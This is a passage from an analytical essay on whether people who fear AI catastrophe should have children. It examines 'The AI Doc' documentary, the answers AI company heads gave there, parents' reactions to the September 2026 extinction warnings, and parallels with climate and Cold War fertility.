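Few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but 52% said these difficulties did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Respondents were volunteers, so people who were struggling may have been more eager to answer, while the survey probably missed anyone who had already burned out and left. Many also worked on causes other than AI.

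Trouble switching off was about three times as common as fear of death, so the typical respondent sounds more like an overworked professional than someone mourning the future. An EA Forum member made a similar point by comparing the results with surveys of early-career academics, about half of whom had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. In *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a psychotherapist who treats people in the field agrees that their problems are "not just doomerism", but thinks many arise because AI safety is an unusual field to work in.

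Another member objected that academics have bad pay and little job security, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. The first member replied that many people enter AI safety through programmes lasting a few months, then have to apply for another fellowship, grant or job. This kind of job insecurity is a familiar reason to put off having a baby, whatever a person's p(doom).

The survey's main questions were about psychological difficulties and what helped with them, not about family plans, so it can't show whether distress leads people to forgo children. The climate change research that Asparouhova cites is more relevant, but the evidence isn't much stronger. In a survey of about 600 Americans aged 27 to 45, 96.5% were concerned about how their children would fare in a changed climate. However, the researchers didn't choose the participants at random, and Asparouhova warns against treating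 the figures as representative.

The decision could also cause the distress. Salamon became depressed after she gave up trying for a child, and she blamed her depression partly on suppressing that wish. Some people in Greenberg's survey said that starting concrete work had eased their anxiety, which gives Asparouhova's argument some support. But such work can also be hard to stop thinking about, and it may leave people even less time for a family.

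## "The AI Doc": the same question put to lab heads, critics and optimists

Daniel Roher was expecting a son while making *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 2026 documentary he directed with Charlie Tyrell. He asked the people he interviewed, including the heads of three leading AI companies, whether they would have a child now. Jurkovic and the people who replied to him had all chosen to write about family life and AI, whereas Roher raised the subject with his interviewees himself.

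Roher had won an Oscar for *Navalny*, about the Russian opposition leader. *I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that Roher began working on a film about AI in 2023, around the time he and his wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, learned they were having a baby. The subject had felt almost impossibly large for a 90-minute film, and the baby gave him a way to ground it. Tyrell's child was born within a week of Roher's. In POV's *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*, Tyrell said he had all the same panics and was glad he had them off camera.

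The film premiered at the Sundance festival on 27 January and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. Its distributor, Focus Features, advertises it in *The AI Doc* (2026) as the story of a father-to-be trying to understand "all this AI insanity". *Apocaloptimism* (Chatfield, 2026) describes an "apocaloptimist" as someone who accepts that an apocalypse is possible but stays hopeful enough to fight for a better outcome.

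Roher starts with people who fear AI, such as Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. He then looks for reassurance and finds optimists such as Peter Diamandis, the founder of XPRIZE, which runs technology competitions. Mowshowitz, in *Movie Review*, lists a third group, critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who appear in a part about deepfakes, inequality and AI's use of power and water. The company heads come next, and the film ends with an appeal for political action.

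Roher wanted to interview five company heads. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined, and Elon Musk of xAI accepted but then said he was too busy. According to Splice Today's *Will AI Destroy or Save the World?* (2026), Zuckerberg and Musk are each represented by an empty chair.

### What they answered

According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky says in the film that he won't have a child given how history has gone. Liedtke (2026), in *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk*, goes further, saying that Yudkowsky advises against bringing any more children into the world. But Mowshowitz says the worried interviewees don't try to dissuade anyone else. The two accounts describe different positions, because someone can refuse to have children without thinking everyone else should refuse too. When Roher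 asked about the collapse of humanity, Yudkowsky answered clearly that he expected "the abrupt extermination".

Many of the other worried people also said no, and some wanted to deal with AI first and then decide. According to Reeling Reviews' review of *The AI Doc*, none of the worried people thought having a child now was a good idea.

When Roher told Harris that he had a baby on the way and asked whether we are doomed, Harris replied, "It's not good news." According to Splice Today, he also said that some of his acquaintances who work on AI risk "don't expect their children to make it to high school". Reviewers quoted this line more than almost anything else in the film. In Chatfield's version, the researchers "casually admit" it themselves, but Harris was passing on what he believed about people he knew.

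If Harris is right about these people, they think their children will more likely than not die before about age 14. Some may have become this worried only after their children were born, so their example doesn't show that people with such fears go on to have children. It would be useful to ask them whether they regret having children, but Harris doesn't name them.

Almost all the optimists said there had never been a better time to have a child or to be one. Book and Film Globe's *'The A.I. Doc' Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* quotes Diamandis as expecting "a glorious period of human transformation", with patient AI tutors and better health care for every child. In one optimistic vision, Roher's son could live on a Greek island as a poet or painter.

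Business Insider collected the AI companies' answers on 30 March. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, said, "I think it's a great time to have a kid", according to Briefly's *The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts*. She said she and her husband would "probably have another kid at some point". Altman called parenthood "this momentous thing that feels both exciting and overwhelming". He said he stayed up every night reading books about raising a child, and that he wasn't worried about children growing up with AI.

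Yoonseo Lee of the Korean outlet DigitalToday reported Business Insider's account, and some of the wording changed in translation. Daniela Amodei's "probably", for example, became "might", so this report paraphrases the other two answers. Hassabis said that having children is a wonderful idea and that children are magical. Dario Amodei said there was too much uncertainty and people should just do what they were going to do. He acknowledged that this wasn't a satisfying answer, but said it was the only one he could give.

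Altman appears in the film as an expectant father, so he probably gave his answer before his son was born in February 2025, more than a year before the film reached cinemas. Forecasts have changed a lot since he spoke.

### Does p(doom) predict the answer?

At first sight, the answers match the speakers' views of the risk. Those who expect catastrophe said no, those who expect plenty said yes, and Dario Amodei, whose estimate of the risk falls in between, wouldn't give either answer. The table lists each speaker's answer with their statements about the risk and their own family. It also includes Musk, who would have been the most interesting addition to the film. A dash means there is no widely reported answer.

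| Person | Answer in the film | Stated risk from AI | Own family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Not in this timeline | Expects extinction unless people stop building superintelligence | Doesn't plan a child |
| Dario Amodei | Do what you were going to do | 25% that things go "really badly" | — |
| Daniela Amodei | A great time to have a kid | — | Has a child, probably wants another |
| Sam Altman | Exciting and overwhelming | — | Was expecting his first |
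| Demis Hassabis | A wonderful idea | — | Became a father at around 30 |
| Elon Musk | Didn't take part | 10–20% chance of extinction | Reportedly at least 14 children |

Only three of these six people have a well-known figure or forecast, and one of them, Musk, isn't in the film. StationLM's *The Last Invention* gives the numbers for Musk and Dario Amodei. Musk's estimate isn't far below Amodei's, yet he has a large family and has warned that civilisation will crumble unless people have more children. If he had said so in the film, the link between worry and answering "no" would have looked much weaker.

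Mowshowitz is another exception. He finds the film's case for danger convincing and thinks its optimists hardly offer an argument, but he sides with them on having children because he thinks children are "far better off with whatever time you can give them" than if they had never existed. He and Yudkowsky both expect AI to go very badly if companies keep building it, so they disagree mainly about whether a life that may be cut short is worth starting.

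The siblings at Anthropic founded the company together and presumably know much the same things about AI, yet she was enthusiastic and he was not. She may simply think the risk is lower, since Mowshowitz noticed that she talks almost entirely about the benefits of AI and appears among the optimists. But she was also talking about her own family, while he was advising strangers, and someone who is sure they want another child may still be reluctant to tell millions of people that it's safe to have one.

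The interviewees mostly answered different questions. Yudkowsky said what he would do himself, and Diamandis made a claim about history. Hassabis praised children, which is compatible with any estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. Altman described how it felt to be expecting a child. According to Splice Today, when Roher asked him whether having children was a good idea at such a moment, Altman noted that he was an expectant father too. His reply shows that he had chosen to have a child, but not whether he had considered AI when making that choice.

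### Thirty people in 104 minutes

About thirty people appear in the film, so each would get less than three and a half minutes on average even if Roher's family took up no time, and somebody had to choose what to keep. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Movie Review* pointed out that a filmmaker can ask many questions and include only the answers that fit the story. Another would bet that at least some pessimists spoke warmly about having children and that Roher cut those remarks to keep the story simple. Neither reader had evidence of this, but the suspicion is reasonable because worried people with children aren't hard to find, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, is in the film.

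Roher also talked to the optimists because, after the first round of interviews, he wanted a way to stop panicking. Mowshowitz admires him for making this so explicit, but someone looking for reassurance will tend to find people who reassure him.

The film includes almost nobody who thinks AGI is far off. fitzyhistory, in *The AI:Doc Should Be Required Viewing in Schools*, recommends it but notes that it leaves out Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two prominent sceptics of imminent AGI. People who expect AGI later have the simplest reason to say yes, since in their view AI shouldn't make much difference to whether someone has a baby this year. Without them, having a child looks like a bet on utopia. Most parents aren't making that bet, and they don't need to if the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right.

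The interviews don't show how common any answer is among people who work on AI. Lee concluded that leading figures in the industry "largely answered 'yes'", but that summarizes only four people, two of whom are siblings. A few interviews can still rule out sweeping claims. Unless Daniela Amodei and Altman are misleading everybody about their own families, it isn't true that everyone who builds AI privately thinks having children is reckless. And a person can run an AI company, put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, and still not advise people against having children.

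### Doing what you were going to do

Dario Amodei's answer deserves more attention than the others because it is advice, and because many people are in the position he describes. They have read forecasts that differ by decades and risk estimates ranging from almost nothing to almost certain. Asked for his estimate, Scott Aaronson wrote in his own *Movie Review* that anything from about 10% to about 90% was defensible, depending on what counts as apocalyptic. Can people this unsure do better than carry on?

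Uncertainty about a risk often doesn't change a plan, because every plausible estimate leads to the same choice. Suppose three couples all want a child and think the chance of a catastrophe while the child is growing up is between 10% and 25%.

- The first couple would go ahead at any risk below 50%. They can stop reading forecasts, since nothing in their range would change their minds.
- The second would go ahead only below 5%. They are just as uncertain, but every estimate they take seriously is too high for them. If they carry on because "nobody knows", they are ignoring their own view.
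- The third has a limit of 15%, which falls inside the range. Here the advice works better than one might expect. If they are that close to their limit, having a child and not having one look about equally good to them, so they lose little by letting their ordinary reasons decide.

So Amodei's advice suits the first and third couples but not the second. It also wouldn't suit a couple who had planned not to have children only because they had once heard that doom was certain. If they now think the risk is 10% to 25% and would accept up to 50%, they should change their plan too.

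People sometimes also defend the same advice by saying that AI might make a child's life much better or much worse, and that the two possibilities cancel out. They might, but not knowing which is larger isn't a reason to think they are equal. Amodei also gave a specific estimate, a 25% chance that things go really badly, and someone who accepts it still has to decide how much that chance matters.

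Whether to keep a plan also depends on the assumptions behind it. Imagine two couples of the same age who want children equally. One was going to try this spring and the other in 2031, after a few years of saving and promotions. Under Amodei's advice, both would carry on as planned. That seems fine for the first couple. But the second chose 2031 on the assumption that jobs and savings would work then much as they do now, and AI has put that in doubt. They should reconsider the plan, and they might well decide to have the child earlier. They could ask whether they would pick the same date if they were choosing for the first time today.

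The advice is weakest when the uncertainty is about to shrink. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in January, Amodei stood by his prediction that AI could perform at the level of Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027. Hassabis gave a 50% chance of human-level abilities by the end of the decade. If Amodei is right, people may learn a lot within a year or so about where AI is heading. His forecast therefore gives some young couples a reason to wait instead of doing what they were going to do, while Hassabis's slower forecast gives them less reason to wait.

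In a later interview for Douthat's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, Amodei wondered whether the distance between the good ending and some of the subtly bad ones might be relatively small, a matter of very slight changes like whether someone eats a particular fruit in a garden. If small differences now can decide how things turn out, then long-range prediction is very hard, which supports his claim to be uncertain. But the endings could still be very different for the people living in them.

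A couple can do almost nothing about how AI changes the world, and this is probably the best reason for them to get on with their lives. In the film, Amodei compares AI to a train that isn't going to stop, and says anyone who steps in front of it will just get squished. That may be true of one company stopping alone, but he still has some influence over how AI is developed. Uncertainty therefore gives him a reason to be careful with his own plans that it doesn't give the parents he was advising.

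Amodei also didn't say how high the risk would have to be before he told people to wait, and Roher didn't ask. If Amodei had said 50%, viewers would know that he thinks a 25% risk is acceptable for a child. If he had said that no risk was high enough, he would have been agreeing with Mowshowitz about short lives, and the talk of uncertainty would have been irrelevant.

### "Are we all gonna die or not?"

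Several reviewers thought Roher was too easy on the company heads. Aaronson's wife, Dana, said he never dropped his "clueless everyman" character and wasted the chance to ask anything deeper than whether we are all going to die. FilmSpeak's review, *The AI Doc*, called his treatment of Altman embarrassing. It said he should have brought up OpenAI's controversies, including a lawsuit over a 16-year-old who killed himself after using ChatGPT, and complained that viewers see only a "would-be dad" who is excited about AI.

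This complaint is stronger than it would be against most films about technology, because a question about somebody's dead child was an obvious one to ask in a film about what AI will do to children. Roher and Altman had congratulated each other on starting families, though, and it is hard to ask such a question after that. Their warmth also makes Altman's impending fatherhood look like a reason to trust him, even though many people who run risky businesses have children.

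The producer Ted Tremper told Ostrovsky that the unsatisfying interviews were deliberate, because they show that even the people at the top have no plan. Roher was blunter and said that Altman wasn't going to be "derailed by saying something stupid to some schmuck". Mowshowitz thought a friendly approach was right for someone without the expertise to press harder. Roher probably couldn't have won a technical argument with Hassabis, but he didn't need to in order to ask each interviewee how large a risk they would accept for a child of their own.

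Other critics objected to the question about children itself. Vincent, a film critic, thought Roher wanted to reassure audiences that "family is wonderful, and you should have a baby". She saw this as close to Musk's views and out of touch with ordinary people, especially women, who hesitate over the work children involve and end up doing most of it. Lindy was pregnant, yet the story follows Roher's fears, and the men who run the companies could call children wonderful without anyone asking who looks after theirs. Vincent's point also applies well beyond the film. Richard (2026), in *Apocaloptimism, is that even a word?*, wasn't convinced that whether to have children was the main question about AI. He is surely right about AI policy, but the question gave viewers something they could picture.

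DiCristino (2026), in *THE AI DOC*, described the film as mostly about "an expectant father having a full-on — and very reasonable — panic attack", and thought Roher never earned his hopeful conclusion. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* called it an "Unproductive Both-Sides Documentary". But most reviews were favourable, and people who agree on little else liked the film. Mowshowitz notes praise from Rob Bensinger, who had commented on Salamon's story, and from the best-known campaigner for building AI as fast as possible, who posts as Beff Jezos. Bensinger's institute, MIRI, published a viewers' guide, *The AI Doc* (2026), which calls for an international ban on frontier AI development.

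A film that both camps like probably won't push many people towards a decision. Aaronson summed up Roher's conclusion this way: enjoy life and have children if you want, but pay attention and demand that politicians make AI safe. After his son was born, Roher was ready to end the film without the second part, on footage of babies and a promise to be the best husband and father he could be. Lindy called this "kumbaya bullshit", and the film went on to discuss regulation. Roher's advice about children is much like Amodei's, but better in one respect, because he asks parents to do something about the risk as well as live with it.

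Aaronson took his children, aged 13 and 9, to a nearly empty cinema to see the film, in which adults discuss whether children alive today will grow up. He thought he couldn't shield them forever, and they didn't seem especially scared. His daughter said that many of the interviewees seemed like hippies who knew no more about what AI would do than she did. His son, who had hoped for a battle between humans and machines, was bored. Both coped with a conversation that many parents dread, though they may not be typical, since their father talks about AI for a living.

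The film took only about $1.3 million at the box office. Streaming made it available to far more people, and it was on Netflix by 15 September, according to Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026). In the spring, Roher had told POV that looking after a baby was more straightforward than understanding AI, since a baby wants only three or four things. In October, after a run of AI-driven hacks and other incidents, he discussed the film on television again. "I'm really scared," he said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), and he was struggling to separate what he had learned from the rest of his life.

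## Parents after the extinction warnings of September 2026, and whether fear lowers births

Until September 2026, most people who worried about AI and children worked in the field, read LessWrong or had seen a documentary. Then Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," he wrote, and he thought it could happen by the end of the decade. He also wrote that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear privately. Within days the post had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

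Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported. His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Days earlier, Sam Altman, whose son was then about a year and a half old, had joined other OpenAI leaders in saying that AI was speeding into a scary phase, though in 2025 he had told Theo Von that the kids would be fine.

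Estimates like Hubinger's were familiar within the field, but most of the public had never heard them. Axios pointed out that inside a lab, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while almost nobody outside would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. That uncertainty doesn't make the estimate reassuring, because a parent who hears "10%, but I'm very unsure" can't rule out 3% or 30%.

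The public had also heard some warnings before September. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some people in AI safety were spreading their message through sponsored posts and partnerships with influencers. One eight-week fellowship took on experienced creators, including one who had recently moved over from BookTok, where people recommend novels. It required 60% of their content to be about AI's effects on society, such as automation or the risk of catastrophe.

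Fortune (2026) criticized Coxon's warning because he offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders ignoring danger, and proposed no legislation. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the claim of looming extinction "absolutely preposterous". Fortune's complaint is fair about the companies' conduct. But Coxon's main claim was about what AI developers believe, and two senior colleagues confirmed it under their own names. A viral post couldn't have settled whether those beliefs are right.

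### What parents said and did

Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three, read the warnings on her phone as she walked home from dropping her children at elementary school in Washington. She stopped a block from where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. Kinder had left the Brookings Institution to start an organisation focused on AI's effects on jobs, so she already knew a lot about how AI might disrupt society. But she told Shammas, in a CNN report published on 28 September, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother."

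*Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of the CNN report, describes several other mothers, including Liz Black, a writer who lives outside Philadelphia. Black thought for a long time about climate change and other dangers before deciding to have a child, but she didn't consider superintelligent computers. Her mother's view that life is worth repeating helped her decide. Her son was born about three and a half years ago, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Now the fear of AI is constantly on her mind, and she feels that a small group of people is holding everyone else hostage.

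Black had been careful, but her list of dangers didn't include the one that now frightens her most. Her case is weak evidence against the idea that a couple can wait to have children until they have thought everything through.

Other mothers were asking in online forums what their decision to have children now meant. One travelled from North Carolina to Washington to press her representatives to halt AI development. Kinder wants mothers to organise and suggested a group called Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk. The name recalls Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which an American mother founded in 1980 after a driver killed her daughter. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, the columnist Steinberg mentions two neighbours in the Chicago suburb of Northbrook, one who confided how worried she was and another who was storing freeze-dried food.

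A reporter looking for frightened parents will find some, so these stories can't show how common the fear is. They are also about people who already have children. These parents can lobby, stock up on supplies or lose sleep, but the only family decision they have left is whether to have another child.

Before September, warnings of extinction had moved few people to act. PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on the issue, drew around 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. In the same period, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a proposed data centre. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) gives three reasons why warning of extinction is a poor way to mobilise people: they avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth,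 and struggle with information unconnected to their own lives.

Having a four-year-old provides that connection, which may be why Kinder reacted so differently as a mother and as a policy researcher. Deciding whether to have a baby also differs from deciding whether to protest, because one more person at a march hardly changes the outcome, while a couple can choose for themselves not to have a child. People who would never campaign about AI might therefore still let it affect whether they have children.

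### Soares's retirement account

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has let his beliefs about AI change another long-term plan, saving for retirement. In October he said on a podcast that he still has the retirement account he opened when he worked at Google but hasn't paid into it for a decade. Asked whether he saw a greater than 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years, he said yes, and that people probably have less than a decade left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

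At those odds, money for old age loses more than half its value to him, so spending it or giving it away makes sense. Being wrong would also be bearable. Someone who skips contributions of $10,000 a year for ten years gives up about $138,000 if the money would have grown by 7% a year. That is a lot, but they can work longer or save more later, and the loss falls mostly on them. A woman who puts off having children from 33 to 43 because of the same forecast may no longer be able to have them.

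Soares shows that a person can hold such a belief firmly enough to act on it for years. But he is an extreme case, having worked on AI risk since 2014 and co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A parent who first heard of the danger in September and puts it at 10% has a much weaker reason to stop saving, and may have forgotten that estimate by spring.

Soares also referred to the C. S. Lewis essay that Julia Wise quotes, in which Lewis says people should be playing tennis and bathing the children when the bomb comes. Soares would prefer them to be "lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties". Having a child led the mother from North Carolina to do much the same about AI.

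### Too early for birth records

A child conceived in the week of Coxon's post would be born around the beginning of June 2027, so birth records can't yet show whether the September warnings discouraged anyone from having a child. A small effect may never be visible, because the number of American births, about 3.6 million a year, often changes by 1% or 2% annually for reasons unrelated to AI, such as housing costs or how many young adults have a partner.

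Polls produce results sooner than birth records do, but they measure opinions. In one poll that Kalaycı cites, 64% of Americans thought AI could seriously threaten humanity's existence. Someone can believe that and still plan to have a child. To learn whether the fear affects births, researchers would have to ask people, before mentioning AI, how many children they plan to have, then find out years later how many they had. If a pollster asks directly whether AI makes people hesitate about having children, some people who never intended to have any will say yes, and so will some who go on to have them.

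### Climate change: hesitation and births

Many polls of this kind have asked about climate change. Scott Alexander's *Please Don't Give Up On Having Kids Because Of Climate Change*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, starts with one in which 39% of young people "feel uncertain" about having children because of it, though he adds that people say a lot of things on polls. Green's *A World Without Children* mentions other polls suggesting that worry about the climate has led a third or more of Americans under 45 to have no children or to expect fewer than they otherwise might.

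The percentages are smaller when surveys ask about something closer to an actual decision. Slashdot's *Is It Ethical to Have Children in the Face of Climate Change?* cites a Pew survey in which 26% of American adults under 50 who don't plan to have children named the environment, including climate change, as a major factor. Among childless people over 50, 6% did. The gap may mean that the fear is spreading, but most of the older group made their choice decades ago, when the news covered the climate less. Some of the younger group may also still have children later.

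Even at face value, the 26% figure implies a modest effect on births. Suppose a fifth of a generation decides against having children, 26% of that group call the environment a major factor, and all of those who do would otherwise have had two children. Fertility would be lower by 0.2 × 0.26 × 2, or about 0.1 children per woman. If the environment was decisive for only a quarter of those who called it a major factor, the effect would be under 0.03. By comparison, American fertility has fallen by roughly 0.5 children per woman since 2007.

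Analysts at Morgan Stanley nevertheless told investors in 2021 that the movement against having children because of climate change was affecting fertility faster than any previous trend. That is very hard to believe, because American fertility fell by more than one child per woman in the 1960s, as the contraceptive pill spread.

Evidence on births suggests that the hesitation affects whether some people have children. The economists Ben Lockwood, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald followed thousands of people in Britain who had no children at the start. Those most committed to a green way of life were less likely to have a child later, even after the economists adjusted for differences such as age, education and marital status. But they measured how people lived, which is a rough guide to how much they feared for a child. People who take up a green lifestyle may also have been less keen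 on children to begin with.

The *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein wrote in 2022 that people who have devoted their lives to fighting climate change "keep having children", whom he could hear in the background of their calls (Hot Air's *Ezra Klein makes the case for having kids despite climate change* (2022) quotes the passage). Both findings can be true despite seeming to conflict, since a group can have fewer children than average and still include plenty of parents. Klein's observation shows that some people who know a great deal about a danger still have children, as several AI researchers have.

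One of Alexander's readers thought climate change was never the real reason, only "a neat excuse" to avoid the responsibilities of parenthood. Other readers replied that they had been seriously considering not having children because of the climate, and that his essay had made them reconsider (Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021)). If an essay could change their minds, fear was probably part of their reason. Nobody seems to have checked how many of them became parents. *Against anti-natalism*, an essay from the EA community, argues that anyone who doesn't want children can simply not have them, and doesn't need climate change as an excuse.

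### What carries over from climate to AI

Meghan Kallman and Josephine Ferorelli, founders of the project Conceivable Future, spent years hosting house parties where people talked about climate change and having children. Guests often feared that a hotter, more violent world would harm a child, and that having a child would add to environmental damage through carbon emissions, rubbish and nappies.

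Some people hesitate to have children because a child would add to carbon emissions. This worry has no real equivalent with AI, since a child doesn't make superintelligence more dangerous except by keeping a parent from safety work, which few parents do. Climate polls therefore pick up a motive that AI polls wouldn't, which is a reason to expect AI to deter fewer people from having children.

Alexander could reassure readers about the danger climate change poses to their children because climate scientists don't expect the world to end. There is no similar consensus to reassure parents about AI, and several of the people who know most about it are giving the warnings.

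Alexander also argued that worried people who forgo children harm their own cause, because children tend to share their parents' politics. He estimated that if climate worries had led 5% of people in the last generation to avoid having children, Donald Trump would have won the 2020 election. A reader objected that would-be parents could spend the time and money on changing minds instead. Alexander agreed that full-time activism would do more good, but doubted that the people he was writing for were planning any (Astral Codex Ten). Neither of his arguments works well for AI on short timelines, because a baby born in 2027 can't vote until 2045, and people like Nikola Jurkovic do intend to spend the time on work.

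Other parts of the climate debate resemble the one about having children before AGI. Ferorelli described people who think that if they commit to activism, they won't have time to raise a child in the next decade, which was Habryka's worry in 2021. Kallman had said publicly that she read the news every day for some sign that things were improving enough for her to have a child. Someone who follows AI in the same way has even more news to read. When Green asked what would have to change, Kallman said there was no threshold, and that she couldn't promise any child a safe future. She was in her thirties and hadn't decided.

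### Births during the Cold War

Fear of nuclear war resembles fear of AI more closely, because both are fears of sudden mass death that governments might be able to prevent. If such fear greatly lowered births, American records from the Cold War should show it.

Fertility in the United States peaked during the baby boom, at about 3.7 children per woman in 1957, when both superpowers already had hydrogen bombs. It then fell for almost twenty years, to about 1.7 in 1976, during a fairly relaxed period between Washington and Moscow. In the early 1980s, when fear of war returned, fertility was slightly higher than in 1976.

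Short bursts of alarm had little visible effect on births either. The Cuban missile crisis came in October 1962, so any effect should appear in births from the summer of 1963. American births fell by 1.7% in 1963, but they had fallen by 2.4% the year before and fell by another 1.7% the year after. In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. The film is the closest Cold War parallel to Coxon's post, and fertility rose slightly over the next two years.

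However, a small effect of fear would be hard to see in national birth totals. The pill, legal abortion, and women's education and jobs all changed how many children people had, and could easily have masked a 1% or 2% loss to nuclear fear. The missile crisis lasted less than two weeks, so it had little time to change anyone's plans. And a couple who wanted to postpone a baby in 1957 had worse contraception than a couple today. The records make a collapse in births from fear alone look unlikely, but fear may still have put some people off having children.

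Kallman and Ferorelli spoke to women who had been activists in the 1970s and 1980s, expecting them to have felt the same fears. To their disappointment, the women kept saying they "had kids and it was fine". The women may be remembering accurately, or they may have forgotten how frightened they were, as people do when what they feared hasn't happened.

### From a 1% risk to 10% or 50%

Alexander uses the same generation to make a moral argument. He asks whether it would be fair to have a child if the scientists were wrong and climate change had a 1% chance of destroying the world. He says he can't answer that, but reminds readers that their own parents faced the same question. Nuclear weapons have threatened the world since the Second World War, at some points probably with a much higher risk than 1%, and those parents had children anyway. He is grateful that his did, and concludes that having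 children in a world with a 1% risk of apocalypse is fine.

The gratitude of people born under the threat of nuclear war is weaker support for having children in dangerous times than it seems. We can only ask people who grew up without a nuclear war. They would be just as glad to be alive if the risk had been 50%, so their gladness doesn't show whether a risk of 1%, 10% or 50% was acceptable.

His argument does show that a risk of catastrophe doesn't make an otherwise good life regrettable. How far above 1% it still holds depends on how much danger Cold War parents accepted, and for how long. Nobody knows the true risk of nuclear war in those years, but if it was 1% a year, a child born in 1950 faced about a 17% chance of one before turning 18.

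Hubinger's 10% over a decade is also about 1% a year. If that rate continued, a child born now would face roughly the same 17% risk over childhood. Soares's 50% over a decade is nearly 7% a year, or 71% over a childhood. The table compares these odds with Alexander's example, treating Hubinger's and Soares's figures as exact although both said "more than". The last column counts a full life as one unit of good and shows how many units of bad a life cut short would have to contain for the risk to outweigh the benefit.

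| Source of the odds | Chance of catastrophe before 18 | How bad a life cut short would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's example, 1% in all | 1% | 99 |
| Nuclear war at 1% a year | 17% | 5 |
| Hubinger, 10% a decade | 17% | 5 |
| Soares, 50% a decade | 71% | 0.4 |

At a 1% risk, almost everyone who thinks ordinary lives are worth starting should agree with Alexander, because hardly anyone believes that dying young is 99 times as bad as a full life is good. Hubinger's odds leave more room for disagreement, but to say no, a parent would still have to think dying young is about five times as bad as a full life is good. At Soares's odds, someone who thinks dying young is even half as bad as a full life is good should say no. People who think a short, happy life is good overall, as most of those who answered Yoreth did, can say yes at any of these odds without relying on the example of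 the Cold War.

A nuclear war would also have left survivors, many of them burned, irradiated or hungry. Parents in 1950 faced that risk as well as the risk of sudden death, so in this respect their situation was worse than the quick extinction many people expect from AI. But few of them had ever heard an estimate of the probability. They may have had children because they thought the danger was tiny, or because they didn't think about it. If so, they didn't knowingly accept a 17% risk, and their choice can't guide somebody who has read Hubinger's post.

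Alexander also makes the comparison with past child mortality that Ulisse Mini put to Yoreth. He adds that anyone who thinks well-off Americans shouldn't have children because of the quality of their lives must also think that nobody before 1900 should have had any.

At Hubinger's odds, the comparison with earlier centuries works better than the 1% example, since a modern child facing a 17% risk is still much safer and more comfortable than a child in 1526. At Soares's odds it mostly fails, because a 71% chance of dying before 18 is worse than what children faced then. Whatever the odds, a reader might also accept the conclusion about earlier centuries that Alexander expects most people to reject.

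Alexander had twins by the time he helped write *AI 2027*. His own choice therefore goes beyond his 1% example, but it doesn't show how far other parents should go. A couple who accept Hubinger's figure would be taking a risk that their grandparents may have taken unknowingly. To have a child while accepting Soares's figure, they would need to believe that even a short childhood is worth having.
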